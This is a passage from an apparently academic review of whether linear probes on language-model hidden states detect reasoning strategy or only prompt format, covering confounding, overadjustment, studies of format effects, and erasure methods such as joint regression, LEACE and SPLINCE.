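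Sometimes researchers can separate two things that always occur together. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, treat smoking as two exposures, nicotine and everything else in the cigarette. Smokers get both and non-smokers get neither, but a nicotine-free cigarette would deliver only the second. Suppose nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, the rest of the cigarette doesn't affect blood pressure, and blood pressure and heart attacks have no common cause apart from smoking. Researchers can then use ordinary data on smokers and non-smokers to predict the heart attack risk with nicotine-free cigarettes. They take smokers' risk at each level of blood pressure and average it using the blood pressures of non-smokers.

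With invented numbers, 40 percent of smokers and 20 percent of non-smokers have high blood pressure, and a smoker's risk of a heart attack is 10 percent with it and 5 percent without. The risk for smokers is

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 5% = 7%,

and the predicted risk with nicotine-free cigarettes is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 5% = 6%.

Nicotine therefore accounts for one percentage point. This calculation works because each component has its own route and blood pressure lies on only one of them. Source similarly combines format and demand, but both may affect strategy, and both leave traces in the hidden state. No measured variable lies on the route of just one, so this method can't separate their effects in the three benchmarks.

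Adjusting for source is more workable when the labels record strategy. In the invented deductive benchmark, the model answers 760 questions by elimination and 240 by derivation, so subtracting the benchmark's mean still leaves variation in strategy for a probe to detect. But format also varies within that benchmark, so adjusting for source alone would leave the path through format open.

Option count is a format variable in the ordinary sense. The model receives it before choosing a strategy, and option count may influence that choice. LogiQA and ARC both have four options, so option count can't confound a comparison between them. αNLI always has a different number of options from the other two, so there is again no overlap.

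The options in αNLI are also probably not just format. The task is to choose the hypothesis that better explains two observations, and without the options the model would have to do a different task, coming up with an explanation itself. Dropping two wrong options from a LogiQA question changes the problem far less. Regression can't determine which features of a prompt could change while the problem stays the same, so the researcher has to decide this for each benchmark.

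Response length comes after every other variable in this graph, so it is never a confounder. If the outcome is strategy, length is an effect of the outcome. If the exposure is source and the outcome is the hidden state, length is a proxy for a mediator, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect of source, as Schisterman and colleagues showed for birth weight.

Controlling for length can also create false signals, because length is a collider. Suppose elimination takes more words than derivation, and hard questions take more words than easy ones. Among responses of equal length, those that used elimination will tend to answer easier questions. If the hidden state tracks difficulty, a probe could then seem to detect strategy when it detects only difficulty.

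Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about reaction time. In *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013) used scans of the prefrontal cortex to decode which rule people were applying. The result disappeared when they controlled for differences in reaction time between the rules. They asked whether earlier studies had detected rules or only effects of reaction time and difficulty. But if one rule takes longer to apply because it involves more steps, controlling for reaction time removes some of what the decoder was meant to find.

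Taylor, Rastle and Davis (2014), in *Interpreting response time effects in functional imaging studies*, tried to reconcile the two views using data on reading aloud. They proposed that response time should vary with how much effort a brain process requires, but not with whether the process is engaged. By analogy, a researcher might remove length to look for differences in strategy that go beyond effort, but would then have to assume that the strategies don't differ in length. That seems unlikely for elimination and step-by-step derivation.

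### Does a probe estimate a causal effect?

Someone could object that overadjustment is a mistake in estimating causal effects, and a probe doesn't estimate any. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) likewise say that a probe estimates an association rather than the effect of changing the hidden state. In their example, an accurate probe for refusal justifies the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes it.

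A probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to whether changing the hidden state along its direction will change the model's output. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained probes on Llama-2-7B to predict a named person's birth year. They tested each probe's direction by replacing the hidden state's component along it with the value from another person's prompt, then checking whether the model's predicted decade moved toward that person's. An ordinary least-squares probe had a squared error of 0.07 on the birth year, compared with 0.25 for a ridge probe. But swapping along the least-squares direction left the error in the predicted decade at 13.7, the same as doing nothing, while swapping along the ridge direction cut it to 7.1. They fitted and scored the probes on the same 8,000 prompts, so the least-squares probe's low error may be partly overfitting. They found the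 same pattern in a small transformer for which they had every possible input up to a fixed length.

The objection is right about a bare accuracy score. But a researcher who wants to know only what is decodable has no reason to subtract format, since the original 100 percent accuracy is already enough to establish that. Subtracting format makes sense as a step toward explaining the score, and "format-driven" is a causal explanation, meaning that the hidden states differ because the formats do.

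In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out what these models can show about causes. A decoding model predicts the experimental condition from brain activity, as a probe predicts a label from hidden states. An encoding model predicts brain activity from the condition. They also distinguished experiments where the condition is a stimulus that precedes the brain activity from experiments where it is a response that follows it.

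Decoding alone is inconclusive in both kinds of experiment. Suppose one sensor records a stimulus plus background activity and another records only the background. If the background is 5, they read 6 and 5 with the stimulus and 5 and 5 without it. A decoder that subtracts the second reading from the first recovers the stimulus perfectly, whatever the background. This decoder needs the second sensor even though the stimulus doesn't affect that sensor's reading. A decoder may also not need a brain area that the stimulus does affect. If the stimulus changes one area, which then changes another, the second may add no information once the decoder has the first.

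When the experimenter randomizes the stimulus, an encoding model can show which brain activity the stimulus affects, because any activity that differs between conditions must be an effect of it. If some of that activity adds nothing to the decoder, the stimulus affects it only indirectly. Weichwald and colleagues applied this rule to brain recordings from 18 men who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They concluded that rhythms in higher areas, including the anterior cingulate cortex, changed only because other brain activity had changed.

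A probe that predicts which benchmark a prompt came from is a decoding model of a stimulus, so its weights don't show which parts of the hidden state the prompt affects. The difference between the benchmarks' mean hidden states does show an effect of source, because the researcher chose the source. But changing the source changes both format and demand, so attributing the effect to either one requires varying it separately.

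A probe for strategy, with labels taken from the written responses, is a response-based decoding model. Weichwald and colleagues find that in response-based settings even encoding models are causally ambiguous, because a common cause may produce both the activity and the response. Format is one such cause, but researchers can observe it and adjust for it, which they can't do for most such causes in the brain.

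Language-model researchers have begun to use encoding models too. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) introduces a probe that predicts hidden states from several properties of the text at once, which controls for correlations among the properties and measures how much each contributes. According to the paper, this method can't establish causal structure. If applied to the Qwen3-14B data, the probe also couldn't separate the contributions of source and intended reasoning type.

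Changing the text provides stronger evidence. Amini and colleagues swapped masculine nouns for feminine ones and vice versa, corrected the articles and adjectives to match, and measured how the hidden states changed. Probes predicted gender from representations of whole sentences with more than 90 percent accuracy, but accuracy was only about 60 percent on data that included the altered sentences. Much of the original accuracy therefore came from other properties that usually accompany gender. This causal finding about a probe didn't require subtracting anything from the hidden states.

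### Is a strategy that always follows format just format?

The other, more philosophical objection applies when a model uses elimination whenever the prompt lists options and never otherwise. The format then fully predicts the strategy, so "strategy" might seem to be just another name for how the model processes that format. If it is, a regression that removes both loses nothing.

Format and strategy can be perfectly correlated and still be different things. Format is a property of the prompt, and strategy is what the model does with the prompt. Two models could receive the same four-option questions and encode the number of options in the same way, while one eliminates wrong options and the other derives the answer. If someone deletes the correct option, the first model will probably pick the least bad of the remaining three, and the second may notice that the answer it derived is missing.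 Regressing out format would conceal this difference, because within each model the strategy never varies at a given format.

The objection would be harder to answer if nothing could change the strategy without also changing the format. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Running a model on unmodified benchmarks is like looking at the filings and weighing them. Instructing the model to solve the problem before reading the options, or changing its hidden state directly, might reveal the difference as the magnet does.

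The objection is still partly right. When strategy follows format perfectly, a probe's accuracy alone can't show that it has found the strategy rather than the format. Even if it has found a strategy, that isn't evidence that the model treats deduction differently. Suppose that in the invented benchmarks the model eliminates on every question with options and on no open question. It then eliminates on 80 percent of the questions in the deductive benchmark and 20 percent in the abductive one, even though demand has no effect and the model has no special strategy for deduction.

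## Does format change how models reason?

The overadjustment objection assumes that format affects strategy. If it doesn't, format can't be a mediator, and adjusting for it removes none of the benchmark's real effect on strategy. Researchers have good evidence that the format of a model's training questions changes its written reasoning. They know less about the effect of prompt format, which is the format that probing studies subtract. Listing answer options often changes which questions a model gets right, and a few experiments suggest that it also changes the steps before the answer. But researchers have rarely recorded a model's strategy on the same questions in different formats.

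### Training on multiple choice or on free answers

In *The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025), Lee, Kim and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which already wrote long chains of reasoning, on the same 100,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained on the original free-form problems, and the other on multiple-choice versions with the correct answer and four wrong ones written by GPT-4o. They used reinforcement learning for both, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To compare the effect of format with that of subject matter, they also trained a copy on multiple-choice questions about science and everyday knowledge.

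They tested the trained models on the same questions from three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of the MMLU exam) are multiple choice, while MATH-500 asks for free answers. GPT-4o then classified each response on six criteria, such as whether it worked up from details or down from general principles. The table shows three of these criteria, and each cell gives the figure for the model trained on multiple choice first, then the figure for the model trained on free answers.

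| Share of responses | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up, not top-down | 63.9% / 46.3% | 39.5% / 59.2% | 84.1% / 13.1% |
| Deductive, not inductive | 54.8% / 38.8% | 27.5% / 76.8% | 81.9% / 14.1% |
| Parallel, not sequential | 27.0% / 51.7% | 38.3% / 50.5% | 2% / 34.8% |

(The published table has 0.02 percent in the last cell, but the effect size beside it implies 2 percent.)

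Lee and colleagues report the differences as Cohen's *d*, for which 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. Their values match a formula for comparing two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, usually called Cohen's *h*:

2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂.

For bottom-up reasoning on MATH-500, the effect is 2.32 − 0.74 = 1.58, the largest in the study. Subject matter made much less difference. On GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Redux, the largest effect of format was 1.03, while no effect of subject matter exceeded 0.14.

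The two models also wrote differently on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests. The model trained on free answers wrote longer, more repetitive responses and kept stopping to check its work. It used the word "wait" an average of 8.76 times per answer, compared with 1.89 for the model trained on multiple choice.

Lee and colleagues then blended the two models by averaging their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If *α* is the share of the free-answer model, the blend has the weights

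(1 − *α*) × multiple-choice weights + *α* × free-answer weights.

As *α* rose from 0 to 1, the share of bottom-up responses on MATH-500 fell steadily from about 85 to 15 percent. The changes were more moderate on GPQA-Diamond and less regular on MMLU-Redux. The average can change smoothly even if each response is entirely bottom-up or entirely top-down. For example, a blend that works bottom-up on half the questions and top-down on the other half would have a bottom-up share of 50 percent.

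### Can GPT-4o recognize a strategy?

Most of these results depend on GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o first proposed 4,057 pairs of contrasting strategies to describe the reasoning in a large set of responses. Lee and colleagues clustered similar pairs and kept one pair from each of six clusters. GPT-4o then wrote a rubric for each of the six pairs and decided which side each response matched. The prompt for that decision included the rubric and the response but not the question.

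Four people each read 25 responses and judged whether GPT-4o's analysis of them was reasonable. They found it reasonable 92 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for labels from an earlier scheme. These figures don't show how often the labels are right, because the reviewers didn't label the responses themselves, and a person who reads a fluent explanation may accept it even when the opposite label would have seemed just as plausible.

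The labels seem fairly stable. When Lee and colleagues compared versions of one model with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, the distributions of labels were almost the same, with most effects below 0.1. Random labelling would also produce small differences between models, but not an effect of 1.58 between the two training formats.

It is less clear what the labels measure. In one published example, GPT-4o labeled a response highly iterative partly because it contained phrases such as "Wait, but". A model could get that label by starting to use such phrases, without changing its reasoning.

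The direction of the effects is also hard to interpret. Training on multiple choice made bottom-up reasoning more common on two benchmarks and less common on MMLU-Redux. Lee and colleagues describe the multiple-choice model as exploring several solutions early, like a breadth-first search, and the free-answer model as following one path and checking it repeatedly. But by their own labels, the multiple-choice model developed ideas in parallel less often on all three benchmarks. Their description comes from reading responses to Arena-Hard, so both findings might be true of different tasks, but together they don't support a single general strategy.

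The figures for subject matter on MATH-500 seem to contain copying errors. The effect sizes are the same as in a comparison of two other models, and one is listed as 0.44 for shares of 58.7 and 59.8 percent, although the formula gives 0.02. The percentages for the model trained on multiple-choice mathematics are identical to its percentages on MMLU-Redux. They include 41.2 percent for bottom-up reasoning, but the comparison of formats has 84.1 percent for what appears to be the same training. MATH-500 therefore can't support the claim that format matters more than subject matter, though the other two benchmarks do.

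The count of "wait" doesn't depend on GPT-4o's judgment, so there is little doubt that training format changed how these models write. The labels are only moderately good evidence that it also changed the steps they take.

### Training format and prompt format are different causes

Lee and colleagues changed the model's weights and kept the test prompts the same, whereas a probing study runs one fixed model on different prompts. Their result therefore can't show that a model changes strategy when a prompt lists options.

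It is even compatible with the prompt's format having no effect. A model trained on multiple choice might learn behaviors that it applies to every question, with or without options. The results on MATH-500 suggest this, since those questions have no options and the two models still differed more there than anywhere else.

Training format also changes how often a model is rewarded for guessing. With five options, a random guess is right one time in five, while a guess at a free-form mathematics answer is almost never right. This may explain some of the difference between the two models, because training does less to encourage checking when guesses can earn the reward. Listing options in a test prompt doesn't have this effect, since the model isn't learning from the result.

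Training format is a background condition in the causal graph of a probing study. It may determine how strongly the prompt's format affects strategy, but it is the same for every prompt, so it can't explain why hidden states differ between prompts.

Lee and colleagues also found that models tend to use similar strategies on similar questions. Across the three benchmarks, question similarity explained about 40 percent of the variation in strategy similarity. But similar questions often come from the same benchmark and so share a format, and the models could be adapting to the format or to the question. The finding is therefore not clear evidence against the claim that Qwen3-14B reasons in a largely uniform way.

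### Hiding the options until the model has reasoned

Researchers have to ask one model the same question in several formats to find out what the format does. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, did this with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. In one condition, the model saw the answer options before reasoning. In another it never saw them, and in a third it reasoned first and saw them only when it had to choose.

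Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options first than when they never saw them. Some of this gain is just luck, since a model that can't solve a four-option question can still guess. Raman and colleagues correct for guessing with the formula

*E* = (*A*₁ − 1/*k*) − *A*₂ × (*k* − 1)/*k*,

where *A*₁ is accuracy with options, *A*₂ is accuracy without them and *k* is the number of options. Suppose a model scores 90 percent with four options and 60 percent without. If it guessed on the 40 percent it couldn't solve, it would get another 10 percent right and score 70. The remaining 20 points are *E*, which they call exploitation. Nearly every model did better with options than guessing would explain.

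Models might do better with options without changing their strategy much, by deriving an answer as usual, getting it slightly wrong, and picking the closest option. Raman and colleagues found that picking the option closest to the model's free answer accounted for only about 23 percent of the questions that reasoning models answered correctly with options and incorrectly without. In the rest, either the options must have helped in some other way or the grading program marked a correct free answer wrong. The program compared numbers and formulas, and although Raman and colleagues removed questions whose reference answers it couldn't process, it could still reject a correct answer in an unexpected form.

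They also replaced one option in each question with the statement that no other option is correct. In some questions this replaced the right answer, and a model that derives its answer should then detect that the answer is missing. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose the statement 58 percent of the time when it was true and about 6 percent of the time when it was false. So the model often detected that the right answer was missing. In the 42 percent of cases where it picked a wrong option instead, it may sometimes have derived a wrong answer that was on the list.

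These results suggest that options change how models work, but Raman and colleagues measured accuracy and inferred strategy from it. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, read the models' reasoning. They gave models the answer options without the question, then classified 180 written responses by hand. The options came from ARC, also a benchmark in the Qwen3-14B study. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of the responses and agreed with 93 percent of the labels.

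Without the question, the models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false ones, looked for patterns among them, or tried to guess what the question had been. When they guessed at a question, the guess matched the real one in meaning 83 percent of the time if they answered correctly and 9 percent of the time if they answered wrongly. Balepur and colleagues also classified the responses to the complete questions, in which the models still eliminated options and looked for patterns but no longer guessed at the question. They sometimes used shallow cues, such as whether an answer looked like a textbook example, but usually after they had solved the problem.

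Elimination is therefore part of how models answer ARC questions. The study doesn't show how often the same models would consider and reject possible answers if the question came without options, so it leaves open how much the list contributes. Written reasoning may also differ from what the model does internally. Balepur and colleagues ran several checks, such as planting a duplicate or absurd option and confirming that the models either mentioned it or changed their answer, but they still treat the written reasoning as only "soft evidence".

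Raman and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B, and the Qwen3 family gained more from reading the question and options together than any non-reasoning model did. But every prompt in the study by Sahoo and colleagues listed options, so the relevant difference there is between two options and four. The evidence that this difference affects reasoning is weaker. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways ...* (Song, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found no significant difference in accuracy among two, three and four options. The number of options could still change a model's strategy without changing its accuracy, but we shouldn't assume that it does.

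### The choice can change when the reasoning doesn't

A model that gets more questions wrong in one format may reason just as well in that format but choose the wrong final answers. Song and colleagues measured reasoning and final answers separately, having people grade the reasoning and scoring the answers automatically. They used 300 grade-school mathematics problems and 300 deduction problems about where people and objects are, and posed each problem in short-answer, multiple-choice and true-or-false form. The five models they tested, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, are now old.

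On the mathematics problems, format mostly affected the final choice. Song and colleagues made 15 comparisons between short-answer and multiple-choice questions. The share of correct final answers differed significantly in 10, but the share of correct reasoning differed in only 3. The gap was widest when the correct choice was always "Something else". GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80 percent of those problems but chose the correct option on 17 percent. It would work out the answer, fail to find it in the list, and choose one of the listed answers instead of "Something else".

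True-or-false questions had a different effect. Models tended to answer "true" or "false" before solving the problem, so Song and colleagues had to add an instruction to solve it first. Gemma 7B, a small model from Google, mostly just answered "true". It chose correctly 98 percent of the time when the proposed answer was true and 10 percent of the time when it was false, while its reasoning was correct on 57 and 46 percent of those problems, respectively. Guessing before writing out a solution is a different strategy from solving first, so the prompt format probably did change the strategy here, at least in weaker models.

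The deduction problems provide more evidence of a change in reasoning. The share of correct reasoning differed significantly between short-answer and multiple-choice questions in ten of 15 comparisons. GPT-4o's reasoning was fully correct on 82 percent of the short-answer problems, but on only 42 percent when the correct choice was always "Something else", even though it chose correctly on 84 percent of those. The options may have led it to rule out the listed places without working out where the object was. But the graders counted reasoning as correct only if every step was correct, so GPT-4o may instead have followed its usual approach and left steps out. Song and colleagues didn't grade which strategy the reasoning followed, so their figures can't separate these explanations.

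Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, also have trouble choosing among the options. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) had models answer each question freely, then included that answer in a multiple-choice version of the prompt. Accuracy still varied with the layout of the options. Since the prompt already contained the model's own answer, the paper attributes the variation to how the model selects an option.

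Restrictions on the output are harder to interpret because they can affect both the reasoning and the final choice. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) first used ARC prompts that allowed only an answer, even in the condition meant to encourage step-by-step reasoning. A follow-up with 500 questions let four model configurations write a short rationale if they put the answer on a final line in a fixed form, and their accuracy rose substantially. A model that has to reply with only a letter can't write out intermediate steps, so the restriction may have ruled out a reasoning strategy. But the new prompt also made it easier to give the answer in the form the grader expected, and the paper concludes that both effects contributed.

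### Accuracy, wording and length are poor measures of strategy

A model can also change its strategy and still get the same score. Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, tested this with puzzles whose characters either always lie or always tell the truth. They asked models to use particular strategies and labelled 100 responses per prompt by hand. One strategy was supposition following, in which the model assumes that a character is truthful and looks for a contradiction. Another was chain construction, in which the model links the statements step by step to reach a conclusion.

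When the prompt didn't specify a strategy, Microsoft's Phi-4 used supposition following in 88 percent of responses and chain construction in 12 percent (a response could count under more than one strategy). When the prompt asked for chain construction, 61 percent of responses used it. Accuracy barely changed, from 47.2 to 49.0 percent. A DeepSeek model's use of chain construction rose from 11 to 53 percent, while its accuracy fell from 63.4 to 62.5 percent. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the prompt had no effect.

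Zhang and colleagues varied an explicit instruction rather than adding options or changing the layout. Their results show that a prompt can change a model's strategy and that models have strong defaults. To change the strategy, a change in format would have to overcome those defaults without an explicit instruction.

Differences in wording cause the opposite problem, because they can look like a change in strategy when there is none. For example, one response might say that all birds have wings and penguins are birds, so penguins have wings, while another makes the same argument in set notation. In *StyleBench*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared five prompted "reasoning styles" on 15 open models, and these styles include differences in both wording and strategy. One style compresses the reasoning into symbols. Another explores several branches and takes a vote, which requires steps that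 a single chain of reasoning doesn't have. They also found that small models often guessed early and followed style instructions poorly, so a researcher can't assume that a model used the requested style.

Length has the same weakness, because a longer response may contain an additional check or just repeat itself. To show that format changed the strategy, researchers need to find a difference in the intermediate results, in the order the model reaches them, or in whether they depend on the options. The 8.76 uses of "wait" in the study by Lee and colleagues would be evidence of a changed strategy only if the model did something different after writing the word.

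### A model can encode the prompt type and ignore it

The clearest contrary evidence comes from *Think Less, Code Better*, a 2026 paper from the student research workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics conference. Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues gave four small code-writing models programming problems with and without a comment telling the model to think step by step, then trained linear probes to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. In every model, the probes passed 90 percent accuracy within the first four layers.

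The comment had very different effects on the code. The table shows results on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. "Base" models are trained only to continue text, while "instruct" models are further trained to follow instructions. For DeepSeek's base model, the paper reports accuracy but not length.

| Model | Change in problems solved | Change in average length |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, base | +13.4 points | −64 tokens |
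| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, instruct | −15.2 points | +112 tokens |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, base | −2.4 points (not significant) | not reported |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, instruct | −1.8 points (not significant) | +2 tokens |

About a third of the Qwen instruct model's drop in accuracy came from responses being cut off. Ghoshal and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens, and the comment raised the share that ran out of space from 1.2 to 9.1 percent. None of those responses solved the problem. The model also did worse when it finished within the limit, solving 52.3 percent of problems with the comment and 66.7 percent without it, so the comment probably also changed how the model wrote the code.

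The reversal between base and instruct models depends on size. The comment lowered the 7-billion-parameter instruct model's score by 0.6 points and raised the 14-billion-parameter model's by 2.4, but neither change was significant. Harm found in a very small model is therefore a poor predictor of how larger models will behave.

Ghoshal and colleagues conclude that the same internal signal leads to opposite behavior. That goes a little too far, because they trained separate probes for each model. The probes show that every model encodes the presence of the comment, but not that they all encode it in the same way. It is also unsurprising that the models encode it, since the comment is part of the prompt.

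In the DeepSeek instruct model, the comment is easy to detect in the hidden states but barely affects the length or accuracy of the code. If strategy is also unchanged, subtracting the prompt type would remove only a nuisance. In the Qwen instruct model, the same subtraction might remove part of a real change in how the model works, which is the overadjustment objection. The probes succeed on both models, so a researcher who looked only at probe accuracy couldn't tell the two cases apart.

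## Can format be removed while the strategy is kept?

Researchers can remove format and keep the strategy if they have labelled the strategy on every prompt and each strategy occurs in each format. Several statistical corrections then work, at least in theory. Removing a nuisance variable has also improved results in related fields, mostly where the variable was only weakly related to the signal. But no correction works on data like those from Qwen3-14B, in which each type of reasoning comes from a different benchmark.

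### Regressing on format and strategy together

Ordinary residualization predicts the hidden state from format alone, so the coefficient for format also absorbs whatever part of the strategy format predicts. Neto (2021), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization*, puts both variables into the regression. For each number in the hidden state, a researcher fits

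*h* = *aS* + *bF* + noise,

where *S* is the strategy and *F* the format, and then subtracts only *bF*.

In the invented set of 2,000 prompts, where format and strategy have a correlation of 0.9, the joint regression finds *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 on the strategy coordinate. It therefore subtracts nothing, and the probe stays at 84.1 percent instead of falling to 56.1. On the format coordinate, it finds *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and subtracting *F* leaves only noise.

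Neto proves that the corrected coordinate keeps a covariance of *a* with the strategy, while plain residualization leaves *a*(1 − *ρ*²), as derived earlier. The proof covers cases in which the label affects the features, which in a probing study means that the model has already chosen its strategy when researchers record the hidden state.

To correct a held-out prompt, the researcher subtracts *bF*, using the *b* from the training prompts. This requires knowing the new prompt's format but not its strategy, so the correction doesn't reveal the strategy the probe has to predict. The corrected probe's accuracy also changes less when the mix of prompts changes. If a new test set pairs format and strategy at random, a probe on the jointly corrected strategy coordinate is still right 84.1 percent of the time. If the researcher had subtracted 0.9*F*, as residualization does, accuracy would rise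 from 56.1 to 75.6 percent, although the model had not changed.

In an earlier paper, *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (2020), Neto tested the method on images of handwritten digits. A network had to separate digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. In the training images, 98 percent of the low digits were green and 98 percent of the high digits were red. Neto then lowered both shares in steps to 10 percent in the test images. The uncorrected classifier got steadily worse, while the corrected one stayed accurate. Balancing the colors only in the training images helped less, because the features of the test images still varied with color.

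Hidden states may be harder to correct than these features. Neto used the network's last hidden layer, where training on the digit labels makes the features fit a linear classifier well. Language models aren't trained to report their strategy, so the features in their middle layers may not fit one as well. If the model represents elimination differently when the prompt lists options than when it doesn't, the equation above is wrong. The researcher then needs to add an interaction term between strategy and format, and needs enough prompts of all four kinds to estimate it.

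### Why some information about format should remain

A probe for format will still succeed after joint regression. In the example, the sign of the strategy coordinate predicts the format 80.7 percent of the time, because elimination usually occurs with a list of options. A researcher using that probe as a check would conclude the correction had failed.

Joint regression subtracts only the direct trace of the option list, so a probe can still detect format from the information that remains. If format drives strategy, the researcher wants to keep that information, because removing enough of it to bring the format probe down to chance would also erase the strategy.

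A better check is to test for format within each strategy. Among prompts where the model uses elimination, the corrected hidden state should contain nothing that predicts whether the prompt listed options. Neto tests this using partial correlations between the classifier's prediction and the confounder, holding the label fixed. In the digit experiment, these correlations clustered tightly around zero after the correction and were far from zero without it. They spread widely when Neto fitted straight lines to simulated data with curved relationships, so the check can detect a correction that didn't work.

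Passing it doesn't show that format drives strategy, because the joint regression subtracts the same amount if both merely follow from the topic.

### Erasing format within each strategy

Another repair is to compare formats only among prompts that share a strategy. In the example, where the strategy coordinate comes first, the average hidden state for elimination is (1, 1) with options and (1, −1) without them. The difference, (0, 2), lies entirely along the format coordinate, so erasing that direction leaves the strategy coordinate unchanged. The difference between formats across all prompts is (1.8, 2), and erasing that direction would damage the strategy too.

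Klein tested this kind of erasure on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in the same study that found surgeon-or-nurse classifiers responding to gender. The study used four pairings of a property with a nuisance, and the two matched in 90 percent of the training data. For each pairing, Klein fitted 70 ordinary linear probes, varying the layer and the fitting method, and measured how far each probe's score moved when a text was edited to change only the nuisance. The table gives the range of these shifts among probes that were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one, as a percentage of the distance between the two classes.

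| Property | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 54–83% | 25–63% |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 9–42% | 11–33% |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 11–22% | 6–25% |
| Negative product review | Negation | 3–12% | 2–11% |

Accuracy did not reliably predict which probes were sensitive. Among reasonably accurate probes, the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting. Probes could also pick up a nuisance that had no natural relation to the property. Ordinary negative and positive reviews use the first person about equally often, but the probes became sensitive to it once the training sample linked it to negative reviews.

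Klein then erased the nuisance differences measured within each class and refitted the probe. On Qwen2.5-7B, swapping the gender in a biography had moved the occupation score by 0.22 of the distance between surgeon and nurse, but after erasure it moved the score by only 0.07. The effect of first-person wording fell from 0.17 to 0.07. The probe was as accurate as before.

Some sensitivity remained after erasure, and quite a lot remained in the restaurant reviews. The most accurate Qwen probe moved by 0.69 when only the opinion of the food changed, and the best choice that included erased probes still moved by 0.34. Erasure removes only the average differences in the training sample, and an edit can probably shift a hidden state in other directions too.

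Erasing a direction can also remove some of the wanted signal. In the restaurant reviews, the directions for service and food had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83. At 0.83, deleting the food direction shrinks the distance between good and bad service to √(1 − 0.83²), or 56 percent, of its original length. Klein's probes still lost little accuracy. Joint regression avoids this loss because it subtracts an amount that depends on each prompt's format and leaves the direction in place.

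Klein also selected probes by testing them only on examples where the property and the nuisance disagree. In the invented data, these are the 100 exceptions, where the strategy coordinate is right 84.1 percent of the time and the format coordinate only 15.9 percent. Wherever the default probe was sensitive, selecting ordinary probes this way lowered sensitivity by 0.02 to 0.15, with almost no loss of accuracy. A probe that predicted the opposite of the nuisance would also score perfectly on these examples, so Klein treats the test as a stress test, not as proof of validity.

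Changing "he" to "she" doesn't change a surgeon's occupation, so any resulting change in the occupation score is an error. Format edits differ because adding options to a question may change the model's strategy, in which case a good strategy probe's output should change too. The researcher therefore has to label the strategy again after each edit.

### Protecting a chosen signal

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, called SPLICE in an early version of the paper. SPLINCE extends LEACE by requiring that the hidden states' covariance with a second, chosen label stay exactly the same. To use it here, a researcher would erase format and protect strategy.

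An ordinary linear probe does no better after SPLINCE than after LEACE. In the invented data, SPLINCE has to take the strategy coordinate minus 0.9 times the format coordinate, which has no covariance with format, and multiply the result by about 5.3. This restores the covariance with strategy to its old value of 1, but it also raises the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to about 7. A new linear probe is right 54.9 percent of the time, exactly as after LEACE. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that two projections that erase the same directions lead to the same predictions once someone refits a linear classifier without regularization.

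The choice of method matters when the classifier is regularized (fitting penalizes large weights) or when nothing is refit. In one experiment, Holstege and colleagues edited the last layer of Llama models that were completing sentences about professions. They erased gender stereotypes (plumbers are men) and protected factual gender (waitresses are women). The table shows how much a one-unit rise in each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she".

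| Model | Score | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.6 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Factual | 15.7 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 4.0 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual | 19.0 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLINCE kept more of the factual signal than LEACE did, but the signal ended up stronger than the original in one model and weaker in the other. Holding a covariance fixed can still change the model's behavior. The method also sometimes fails in middle layers, where researchers studying reasoning would often want to intervene.

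SPLINCE also differs from joint regression in aiming to remove everything about format that a linear probe can find, including what format predicts about strategy. It therefore removes too much if format drives strategy.

### Where erasing a nuisance has helped

Plain erasure can work very well when the nuisance and the signal are nearly unrelated. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) studies embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole text. Researchers search and sort documents by the distances between these vectors, but texts in the same language or from the same source tend to lie close together whatever they are about. In a set of Swiss court summaries, the main axis of variation separated German from French almost perfectly.

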